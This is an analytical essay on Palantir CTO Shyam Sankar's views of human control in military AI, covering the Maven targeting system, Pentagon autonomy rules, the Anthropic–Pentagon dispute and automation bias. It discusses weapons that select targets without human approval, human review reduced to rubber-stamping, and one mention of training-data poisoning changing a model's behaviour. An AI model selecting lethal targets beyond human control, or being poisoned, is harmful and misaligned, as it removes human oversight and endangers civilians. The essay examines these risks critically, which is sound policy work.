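# Shyam Sankar on Human Judgment, Targeting and Autonomy in Military AI

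## Sankar's role, the Maven system and the meaning of human control

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir Technologies, the American software company that builds the Maven Smart System. Maven is the US military's main AI-supported software for finding and striking targets, and American forces used it in the 2026 war in Iran. Sankar holds that people make the decisions in this kind of warfare, that AI extends what they can do, and that fears of machines waging war by themselves are misplaced. Whether he is right depends partly on what Maven does and partly on what "human control" means, a phrase that people on different sides use to describe different arrangements.

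The host of the Shawn Ryan Show introduced Sankar as Palantir's employee number 13 in *The Future of Warfare* (2025), a podcast interview in which Sankar said government work was about half of the company's business. In June 2025 the US Army Reserve made him and three other technology executives lieutenant colonels. Ross Douthat, in *What Palantir Sees*, an October 2025 episode of his New York Times podcast, asked whether the two jobs conflict. Sankar answered that his Army work is about developing the workforce, that he keeps it separate from anything Palantir does, and that the Army has a process for managing reservists' conflicts of interest.

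Sankar's larger interest is commercial, because he helps run Palantir, which sells the software he defends. When Douthat suggested that it suits Palantir to believe the moral stakes of its work are limited, Sankar called this the "facile view" and said he spends every day building the things that inform his opinion. He knows the system better than nearly all of his critics, but his account still needs checking against someone else's.

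One such account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It is not wholly independent of Palantir, since its sources include the company's demonstrations and unpublished documents. But it also draws on Pentagon presentations and on interviews in *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

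### Project Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, its drones had filmed far more than its analysts could watch, and some cameras ran around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI. Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and has been the main industry partner since. The programme still includes more than Palantir's software, such as separate image-recognition models whose detections feed into the Maven Smart System.

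The software spread quickly after the prototype stage. Albon reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024) that in May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir $480 million over five years to extend Maven to thousands of users at the Joint Staff and five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. CSIS reports that a year later the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion and the software had more than 20,000 users. CSIS extrapolates a present number of roughly 80,000 from Palantir's own statement that users double every six months, so the estimate deserves some caution.

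On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote a memo that made Maven a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. He also moved oversight of it to the Chief Digital and AI Office. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven together with the Joint Fires Network, a related battle-management platform.

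### From a detection to a strike

The kill chain is the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Douthat asked Sankar to walk through one, and Sankar chose a case in which the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, are about to fire a missile at an American destroyer and the US wants to strike first. Sankar listed the steps in general terms, while CSIS describes what a Maven user sees and does. The two accounts fit together fairly well.

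The chain starts when a satellite, drone or ground sensor detects something on the coast. In Maven, a computer-vision model labels the object and draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen. An analyst then has to decide whether the label is correct.

The next step is corroboration because, Sankar said, the military never attacks on a single source of intelligence. Maven mainly helps by putting drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Analysts once had to walk between disconnected terminals and collect printouts. Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The analyst judges whether the radar return and the image show the same object. A person then makes the positive identification, using Maven's label and supporting data to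 decide whether the object is a missile launcher, a decoy, or something else that a tired analyst has mistaken for a launcher.

Then somebody must decide whether the target is worth hitting. Sankar asked whether it was a threat, and whether removing it would make the ship safer or give it more room to manoeuvre. Maven keeps track of the targets, and its language models can help an analyst interpret what the enemy intends, but a commander decides the priority. A military lawyer then checks that the target is lawful and signs off. CSIS describes no Maven function for this legal check. The only legal task it mentions for a language model is searching policy on which intelligence the US may share with allies.

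The software makes its most explicit recommendations when the user is choosing a weapon. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft, ships or launchers that could carry out the strike, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to target. Sankar described the choice as whether to use a $2 million missile on a given target. The user selects an option and orders the strike from the same screen, and the order goes to the crew or weapon system that will fire. Afterwards, someone schedules a drone or satellite to look at the site, Maven displays the images, and people assess the damage and decide what to do next.

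When asked who manages all this, Sankar said the military does, not Palantir, and by CSIS's description a person makes each decision in the chain. But the software influences those decisions. An analyst sees the objects that a model has flagged, with no yellow box around a launcher the model missed, and an officer chooses from a list that an algorithm has ranked.

Two kinds of AI do most of this work. Engineers train computer-vision models on military imagery to find and count particular things, such as vehicles. These models are needed because there is so much imagery. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later and are more flexible. Users can question them in ordinary English. They can also take in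 thousands of detections from the vision models and look for patterns over time, according to Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery. Up to the time of CSIS's account, the language models came from Anthropic, an AI company that fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026, partly over autonomous weapons.

An unnamed official at the same agency told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. No published measurement accompanies those figures. A better-documented comparison comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. A targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.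 An exercise is easier than a war, but that is unlikely to fully explain a hundredfold difference in staff. The comparison covers efficiency and includes no error rate for either cell.

The other 1,980 people mostly gathered data, if Drew Cukor is right. Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that before such software people spent about 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. This is the best support for Sankar's claim that AI extends people rather than replacing them, but it doesn't show how much checking a cell of 20 can do when the number of targets rises, as it did in Iran.

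### In the loop and on the loop

Used in this way, Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends while a person decides whether to use force. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Two arrangements with confusingly similar names fall between these, and the example of the destroyer helps to distinguish them.

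In Sankar's example, there is a human *in* the loop because a person must approve the strike on the coastal launcher. If the Houthis had already fired several missiles, the destroyer's crew might set its defences to shoot down whatever comes in. A sailor would then be *on* the loop, watching and able to stop the firing but not approving each shot. There would be neither form of control if the ship sent an armed drone along the coast, out of radio contact, to find and attack launchers, since nobody would choose the target or be able to call the drone back. Something close to this may already exist. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator.

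A weapon with a human in the loop roughly matches what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon, and one with a human on the loop is closest to its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. The Pentagon still counts a supervised weapon as autonomous because it can select and attack targets without anyone's approval.

Semi-autonomous weapons also have more freedom than the name suggests. They may steer themselves to a target after launch, and the operator may choose a "specific target group" instead of a single object. Two particular launchers parked in one valley would presumably qualify, but "any launcher on this coast" would not, because the Pentagon excludes general types of target. The definition does not settle whether the weapon may search for the two launchers if they drive off in different directions before it arrives, a question adapted from a case raised by Just Security.

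One also cannot always tell from a weapon's hardware how much control a person has over it. Although Anduril, another American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. The drone could operate without that approval, but its users have chosen to require it.

Sankar told Douthat that under military doctrine "there's always going to be a human on the loop". Strictly, "on the loop" does not mean that a person approves every strike, so this is a weaker assurance than his Houthi example, in which people approve the target before anything happens. But Douthat replied by talking about a human *in* the loop, and Sankar did not pick up the difference, so he may have been using the phrase loosely.

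### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense regulates these weapons under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which it first issued in 2012. The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This requirement concerns design and does not oblige anyone to approve each attack. A commander might satisfy it by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. Before the 2023 reissue, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, a phrase found nowhere in Pentagon policy. The reissue did not add the phrase. The word "appropriate" has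 no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained at the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment changes with the circumstances.

The directive does require three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different three to approve it again before forces receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles and similar threats are exempt, so the destroyer's automatic defences would not need the review, but the drone-hunting launchers along the coast would.

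Maven itself probably falls outside the directive. The Department of Defense excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and software that identifies targets and ranks ways to hit them seems to fit that exclusion, even though the missile eventually fired does not. The laws of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's general principles on AI, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", still bind the people who use Maven. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), a defence official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, though it may be a fair description of practice. Just Security knew of no reports that the US had fielded fully autonomous offensive weapons, but it had also found no direct denial from the Pentagon.

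The wording quoted here dates from January 2023 and may be about to change, or may have changed already. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to issue an updated directive and told it to review the directive every year after that. In July Just Security still described the update as pending. The memorandum does not repeat the phrase about human judgment. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command and is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop.

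Congress has been moving in a somewhat different direction. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had backed new limits on military AI. NOTUS reported in June that the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the planning includes "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft does not define this phrase, which the directive applies to weapons and the bill would extend to the kind of work Maven does.

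## Why Sankar doubts that weapons can do without people

Douthat asked Sankar how much a military could do without people, now that drones matter so much in war. Sankar said he was "structurally skeptical" and gave five reasons. He argued that war takes human judgment, that the goal should be to build an "Iron Man suit" for the soldier, and that military doctrine will always keep a human on the loop. He also said that weapons have been partly autonomous since the 1970s, so the new ones differ only in degree, and that there is no evidence for the superintelligence that might overturn these arguments.

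The claim about judgment carries most of the weight.

### Judgment and the rules of the game

Sankar said war is "not a simple game constrained by rules", presumably thinking of games like chess and Go, at which computers beat the best human players. A chess program has the complete rules and the position of every piece, gets a clear result at the end of each game, and can play millions of practice games against itself. An officer looking at the Yemeni coast has none of these advantages. The launcher may be a decoy, and the enemy changes its habits once it notices what gets hit. In Sankar's own example, destroying a target might also turn out to be irrelevant, which sensors can't determine because it depends on the campaign's purpose.

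This is a good argument, but it is only about what works. When Douthat asked why nobody could build an Iron Man robot with the same abilities as the man in the suit, Sankar replied, "I'm not sure you can." Douthat had called human approval "the moral side of this", but Sankar gave a practical answer. If somebody built a machine that did the job well, his argument would give no reason not to use it.

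AI is much closer to such a machine in late 2026 than it was when he spoke. It has solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and AI agents complete long software projects that nobody has reduced to a set of rules. But AI developers get quick and reliable feedback in mathematics and software, because a computer can check a proof or test a program. After an air strike, it may take weeks for anyone to learn what a building contained, if anyone ever does. The recent progress makes it harder to believe that open-ended judgment is beyond machines in general, but it doesn't show that they have it on a battlefield.

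Some of Sankar's own figures are also hard to reconcile with his claim. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) covers an interview he gave CBS that October. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the work fell from 4,000 hours to four. Even if AI was not picking the targets, as Sankar added, the 50 planners presumably used some judgment, and most of it has either passed to software or proved unnecessary.

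A military might also want a weapon whose judgment is worse than a person's. A drone that finds its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, which may be much of the appeal of Russia's V2U. Speed is another attraction, since Sankar told Douthat that the side that gets through the kill chain faster will win. StationLM's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar on Heretics, AI Weapons* (2026) presents a podcast with the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale as a transcript and a summary, and the summary attributes a stronger view to Sankar. It says the real strategic question is how fast a force can observe, orient, decide and act, not whether humans should be "in the loop". If so, requiring a person to approve every strike slows a force down, and commanders under fire will be tempted to drop the requirement. Sankar could fairly reply that quick bad decisions lose wars too, but that reply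 works only as long as the machine's decisions are bad.

### The Iron Man suit

Sankar applies the Iron Man comparison to office workers searching databases as well as to soldiers. In the films, a powered suit gives the man inside it enormous strength. Sankar similarly wants to make service members far more effective at work they are "already trained to do".

His military example is Titan, a truck-mounted satellite ground station that Palantir is building for the US Army with Anduril and two older defence companies. Titan gives soldiers intelligence from distant sensors, so they can fire at things far beyond their own sight. Sankar said four people on the move could do what would once have taken 400 people and a huge supply operation. The four are also more likely to survive than people in a large fixed command centre, which an enemy can find and blow up.

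That is a real benefit, but it isn't much like putting on Iron Man's suit, which makes its wearer stronger. Titan takes 396 people out of the job. The reason for removing them, that an empty truck puts nobody in danger, also applies to the remaining four. The claim about judgment is the only reason to keep those four. The suit comparison is therefore mostly a description of what to build if that claim is right, rather than a separate argument.

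It also assumes that the wearer stays in charge. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, names Sankar among those pressing the military to move faster on AI and warns that operators may come to defer too readily to the software's recommendations.

Sankar has better evidence from civilian work. He described an intensive-care nurse in Tampa who, because of AI, spends less time compiling notes and more time at the bedside. He often sees such workplaces, and there is no reason to doubt the example. But a hospital has no enemy that can take advantage of its decision to keep a nurse, while in war the other side may be trying to act before a human can react. The example is therefore a poor guide to whether soldiers will keep their role.

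### Doctrine and the Anthropic dispute

Sankar mentioned doctrine almost in passing, as something he was "leaving aside". His statement that there is "always" going to be a human on the loop is probably the most reassuring thing he said to anyone worried about these weapons, but it is a prediction about a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. Directive 3000.09 already permits autonomous weapons, and in 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, a supplier that tried to hold it to a firmer limit.

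The military got access to Anthropic's language model, Claude, partly through Palantir, inside Maven. Anthropic accepted military work but set two limits. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, Claude could not spy on Americans en masse or "kill without a human hand", while the Pentagon wanted to use it for every lawful purpose. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) says Anthropic insisted in its contract terms on keeping a human in the kill chain, which is a stricter requirement than Sankar's "on the loop".

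Anthropic refused to give way. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Anthropic's, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In late August a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the label. She accepted that the military should have wide latitude to choose its suppliers, but found that it had retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment, according to a CNN report quoted by the military blogger CDR Salamander in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). Even so, the Pentagon's technology chief said in September that 90 percent of its classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic, as Constantin reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026).

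None of this proves that the Pentagon planned to put Claude in charge of weapons. A customer may demand every lawful use simply because it doesn't want a supplier making its decisions. Sankar seems to share that objection. When the clash came up on Lonsdale's podcast in May, he said the people making these decisions must be "accountable to the American people". He has a point, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. But his argument is about who should set the limit and doesn't settle what the limit should be. Accountable officials could also decide that some weapons need no human on the loop, and the doctrine Sankar relies on would then change.

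In October he told CBS that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, and that the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with openly released ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. That roughly fits the 90 percent figure from a month earlier. Later that month he was more conciliatory in an interview with the technology newsletter Stratechery. He said Palantir had been "stuck in the middle", according to The Next Web's *Palantir CTO tells Stratechery he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic* (2026). He also said that he did not regret the partnership, that Palantir still worked with Anthropic, and that many of those involved had probably handled the dispute badly.

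The Next Web also reported him as saying that Palantir had worked hard since the dispute to let its customers switch safely between models. That work may matter more for autonomous weapons than his opinion of the dispute. If the military can replace a model without any operational impact, one developer's contract cannot keep a human in the kill chain. All the developers would have to insist on the same term, or a law would have to require a human there.

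### The fighter jet and the difference of degree

Sankar told Douthat that fighter jets in the 1970s already had radar that could detect aircraft the pilot couldn't see. The computer reported an enemy, the pilot pressed a button, and another computer guided the missile on its final approach. "Sounds like we've had autonomous weapons since the '70s," he said. On this view, today's weapons extend an old trend, and it is sensational to call them a break with the past.

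His description fits the US Navy's F-14 and its Phoenix missile, which entered service in 1974. When an F-14's radar shows four aircraft and the pilot fires at the second, machines have found the aircraft and will steer the missile, but the pilot has decided which one to attack and when. If something looks wrong, such as an aircraft flying at the height and speed of an airliner, the pilot can hold fire and ask for more information.

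Now suppose the pilot fires a missile into a block of airspace, programmed to attack any enemy fighter it finds there. The radar and steering could be the same, but nobody has chosen a particular aircraft, and if an airliner strays into the block, the software has to identify it. Although the code may differ by only a few lines, the software now chooses the target instead of the pilot, and the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is based on that difference.

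Sankar's best reply is that existing weapons already blur this line. A pilot who fires at a target 100 kilometres away never sees it and relies on a computer to identify it as hostile. According to the StationLM summary, Sankar compares AI weapons to Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, which can fire at incoming missiles automatically. The American Captor mine, in service from 1979, would have been a stronger example because it was autonomous by almost any definition. Moored in deep water, it detected submarines by their sound and released a homing torpedo at one without human approval.

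Sankar is right that autonomy is not new, but more of it may still be cause for worry. The Captor mine attacked one kind of target in places where civilians rarely go, and Aegis defends a ship against objects flying straight at it. A weapon that searches a city for men with rifles must perform a much harder task and can go wrong in many more ways. A long history doesn't make a weapon acceptable, either. Anti-personnel landmines also explode without anyone choosing the victim, and most of the world's governments have joined a treaty banning them, though the United States has not.

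Sankar does sometimes talk as if a lot is changing. In Bloomberg's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Talks Defense Tech Adoption* (2026), an interview from July, he welcomed the money for autonomous systems in the 2027 defence budget and said it would help drive "an entire revolution in how we fight". He also praised recent strikes in Iran, apparently by Saronic, a maker of uncrewed boats that StationLM lists as a company he is involved with. He might say that the revolution is in cost and numbers. He told Douthat that America needs "mass", meaning large quantities of simpler weapons alongside its few very advanced ones.

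### LUCAS

The LUCAS drone is a good example of that kind of mass. Parsch (2025), in *SpektreWorks LUCAS*, describes it as a copy of the Iranian Shahed-136, a cheap drone that flies into its target and explodes. The American company SpektreWorks unveiled it in July 2025 and has published no detailed specifications. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch. If LUCAS works the same way, a person chooses its target, and it is in this respect less autonomous than a Captor mine.

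An upgrade may change that. In May 2026, Shield AI announced that it would install its Hivemind software on LUCAS, with a demonstration planned for the autumn. According to The Aviationist (2026), the software would let the drones operate in coordinated swarms in "degraded and contested environments", which would include places where jamming cuts them off from their operators. Shield AI also claims that one AI-guided drone could destroy a target that previously took 10 to 20 (Newdick, 2026, *U.S. Military’s Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*).

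These announcements describe how the drones would fly and cooperate, but not who would choose their targets. A swarm could divide up a list of launchers that officers had already approved, with each drone finding its own way through the defences. Officers could also send the same swarm to search a valley and attack any launcher it found, in which case LUCAS would be an autonomous weapon. Sankar's "difference of degree" fairly describes the step from one drone to the other, since, as with Anduril's Altius, the hardware may not change at all.

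### The case for a treaty

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons can accept most of Sankar's history, because their objection is to a machine choosing whom to kill. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons from targeting people and requires meaningful human control over other autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, one of its founding members, argues that machines cannot properly judge whether lethal force is necessary or proportionate, since that can depend on reading a person's intentions. It also argues that killing by algorithm violates human dignity by reducing people to data.

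The argument about necessity and proportion is close to Sankar's own claim about judgment, and both could stop holding as AI improves. The argument from dignity would still apply to a machine that never made a mistake. Its difficulty is that an artillery shell can't recognise anyone's dignity either. If using an autonomous weapon led to fewer civilian deaths than using soldiers, a ban would protect a principle but let more civilians die. Supporters of a ban would answer that nobody has shown such a weapon exists, and that it will be too late to object once armies own thousands of autonomous weapons.

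The International Committee of the Red Cross deals better with differences of degree. Since 2021 it has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would regulate the rest by limiting the kinds of target they may attack, how long they may operate and over what area. Under such rules a destroyer could probably keep its automatic missile defences, but no army could release a swarm to hunt soldiers on foot.

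Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. But in December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject and three voted against it. The UN secretary-general had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, and the year is ending without one in force.

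Sankar took no position on a treaty in his conversation with Douthat. His fighter-jet comparison suggests some scepticism, since a careless ban could outlaw weapons that hardly anyone objects to. But his insistence on accountable decision-makers is compatible with a limit set by Congress or a treaty approved by the Senate, because both would come from elected officials, unlike Anthropic's contract.

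### Superintelligence and Skynet

Douthat raised the possibility that AI would become better than any pilot at deciding when to fire, and would give whoever built it first an advantage like that of the atomic bomb. Sankar was "super skeptical". He said there is no empirical basis for expecting steadily improving models to suddenly "turn us into house cats". He thought people in Silicon Valley were filling a "God-shaped hole" with artificial general intelligence, and that predictions of doom helped AI companies raise money. He added that Palantir was "explicitly not building Skynet", the military computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

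His language has since become stronger. In September 2026, Bolt reported his criticism of such fears in *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy*. A month later, in the CBS interview, he spoke of a "mass psychosis" among AI researchers and said that some had taken up smoking to show their faith that AI would cure cancer, according to a passage quoted in *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking* (Gruber, 2026). He named nobody and gave no evidence. He also blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and called it a "doomsday cult". When one researcher put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 percent, Sankar called the estimate theology.

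These arguments are mostly about why people believe in superintelligence, and those people could be right about AI even if he is right about their motives. The one piece of technical evidence he offered Douthat was that the leading AI companies have had to build software, such as ChatGPT and coding assistants, around their models. That shows a model alone was not enough to make a useful product in 2025, but it doesn't limit what a later model with software around it could do in a weapon. His request for empirical evidence is also easier to meet now, given what AI has since done in mathematics. Those results don't prove that a "cliff" is coming, but they are a reason to take the possibility more seriously than he does.

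Sankar told Stratechery that talk of certain utopia or certain extinction denies human agency, and with it the duty to engineer AI carefully. This is a better argument than his one about cults. CEOInterviews.AI's *Shyam Sankar* quotes him telling the industry that "designing safe products is your job". Most people who worry about AI would agree, but many of them worry because they think engineers don't yet know how to make very capable systems safe.

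The argument over superintelligence is largely irrelevant to weapons, though. The Captor mine selected its targets with 1970s electronics, and the V2U reportedly does so with a computer small enough to fit in a drone. Even if Sankar is entirely right about Skynet, armies could still build large numbers of weapons that attack without human approval.

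## Whether fast approval is still human judgment

A person approves each strike, so Maven is not a fully autonomous weapon. But that approval may no longer mean much when software produces targets and plans faster than people can examine them.

In a March 2026 interview quoted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Sankar said the word "targeting" makes the public think of someone shooting, when it is "actually a very bureaucratic, large-scale doctrinal process". In October he told CBS that people jump to the idea that AI picks the targets and that "That's not what's happening", as Stan reported. The US Army's targeting manual gives him some support. According to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, the manual describes targeting as a process that a command repeats, in which the commander has the final say on targets and on how much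 risk to accept.

Whether AI picks targets depends on what "picking" means. By every public account, a person decides what to strike, but often chooses from objects that a computer-vision model has flagged.

### Fourteen seconds a strike

In a March Fox News interview, *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, Sankar asked, "How do you do 2,000 strikes in 48 hours?" and credited both the technology and the service members who use it. That is an average of one strike every 86 seconds. It is consistent with CSIS's account, which says Maven helped the US hit more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Sankar also said that planners can now make 30 attempts at a plan instead of perhaps one, which makes the final plan more accurate.

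He gave the third figure to CBS, saying that planning 1,000 strikes had gone from 4,000 hours of work by 50 people to four hours by one. That is a drop from four hours to about 14 seconds per strike.

Sankar's figure of 14 seconds is for planning, and he did not say that anyone approves a strike in that time. Fourteen seconds is barely enough to read a set of coordinates and the name of a weapon, so the software must be doing nearly all of the planning while the person sets the aims and looks over the result. Planning includes working out which aircraft goes where, with what fuel and at what time, and a computer may well do that better than 50 tired officers. Lawyers and commanders may review the targets separately, which would add hours to the 14 seconds.

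Much of the checking may also have happened earlier. A military usually keeps lists of fixed targets, such as radar sites, that it has studied long before a war. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson distinguished these from "dynamic" targets, which are moving or were not chosen in advance. If analysts spent a week studying a radar site in 2025, that week would not be counted in a four-hour plan in 2026.

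Sankar also named no exercise or document as the source of his figures. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours, a similar but less precise claim.

To judge the review itself, one would need to know how many people checked each target, how long they took, and what they looked at. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the military would have to share how long it takes over each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. Whether those sources were independent would also matter. If a language model writes a summary based on the same detection that put the yellow box on the screen, an analyst who reads both still has only one source.

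The share of targets that reviewers reject would be limited evidence of whether they are exercising judgment. A rejection rate of 1 percent could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers aren't examining the targets carefully.

### How approval becomes routine

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. Sankar would put Maven on the supporting side. The critics argue that support can turn into something close to control without anyone changing a rule.

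Suppose an officer has to review a truck on the Yemeni coast that a model has labelled as a missile launcher. The model picked it out from the hundreds of trucks the drone filmed, so the first thing she learns about it is the label. She has perhaps a minute, because more targets are waiting. She can look at the picture, but she can't find out why the model called this truck a launcher. If a language model offers a reason, that reason may have little to do with how the system got its answer. The labels have been right all morning, so she accepts this one too.

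Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but came round. He then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the machine had flagged them (GZERO Media, 2026). This is one man's experience, and he may have been accepting correct detections that others would check again. But Manson thinks the problem is wider. She says that commanders still make the final call, but that the process leading up to it now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

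Her reporting from 2023 and 2024 gives some idea of how that happens. The people building Maven counted six points in the decision cycle where a human took part. She told Hendrix that computers were replacing the human at three of them, and that the human was becoming a supervisor at another. A person still made the final decision to strike, but therefore relied on earlier steps that fewer people had worked through.

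By Manson's account, Maven's capacity has since risen from about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models to about 5,000 afterwards. If a cell of 20 people did nothing but review targets 24 hours a day, 5,000 a day would leave just under six minutes of one person's time for each. The work may be spread over many cells, so this is only a rough guide to the pressure. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported much shorter reviews in Gaza, where the Israeli military used a different system, called Lavender. It quoted intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each man the program had marked, mainly to confirm that he was male. The Israeli military denied that it used the program this way and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

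Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and experiments have found evidence of it in decisions about killing. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments in which more than 500 people played drone operators. They saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and had to identify it and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people usually changed their answer, about two-thirds of the time in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70 percent to roughly 50.

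Those participants were not soldiers, and they had only a shaky memory to check the robot's assessment against. A Maven analyst has training and can review the drone video, but an analyst with no time to open it is in much the same position as the participants.

Witnesses raised this worry in Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of a bipartisan human rights commission in the House of Representatives. They said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI has a growing role in identifying targets and shortens the time to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International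 USA and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment. Nobody on the list represented the Pentagon or Palantir. The testimony is informed opinion about a risk and doesn't show how long anyone at Central Command looked at a target.

### How often the software is wrong

Hurried checking would matter less if the software were nearly always right. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks it is often wrong. In March, less than three weeks after a missile hit a school in Minab, she told PBS (2026) that Maven's accuracy averaged about 50 percent, "not far from flipping a coin", and had been as low as 30 percent in some situations. She also said that users of an Air Force targeting model believed it was 90 percent accurate when it was 25 percent accurate in practice.

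The Maven figures seem to come from early 2024, when Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while Maven's computer vision did so about 60 percent of the time and less than 30 percent in snow. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since the exercises of that period, but gives no new accuracy figure. A coin toss is also a poor comparison, because a coin has two sides and a vision model chooses among many kinds of object. A single percentage also combines two very different errors. The model may miss a launcher, which then survives, or label a water tanker as a launcher, which may get the driver killed.

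Khlaaf's case against language models doesn't depend on those numbers. She says research has shown that commercial language models are much less accurate in military work than models built for a single military task. The commercial models are also less predictable and easier to tamper with. She cites Anthropic's finding that about 250 altered documents in the training data can change a model's behaviour. She concludes that if these models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for decision support.

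That conclusion follows only if the human check is weak, because an unreliable assistant can still be useful to someone who verifies its work. Manson says the language models sped up the steps around finding targets in images, but did not find the targets themselves. Khlaaf's argument therefore depends on automation bias, which she says decades of research support. She adds that operators often have only seconds to act, and that the military hopes to reach 1,000 targets an hour with Maven. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each target.

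Language models have become more capable since she spoke, but a better model doesn't necessarily lead to better checking. An analyst learns to check labels that are wrong one time in five, but probably stops checking if they are wrong one time in 500, and so misses the error. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that standard model tests miss this problem because they reveal little about how people use AI under stress and in a hierarchy. It adds that developers optimise many language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage people to defer to the models.

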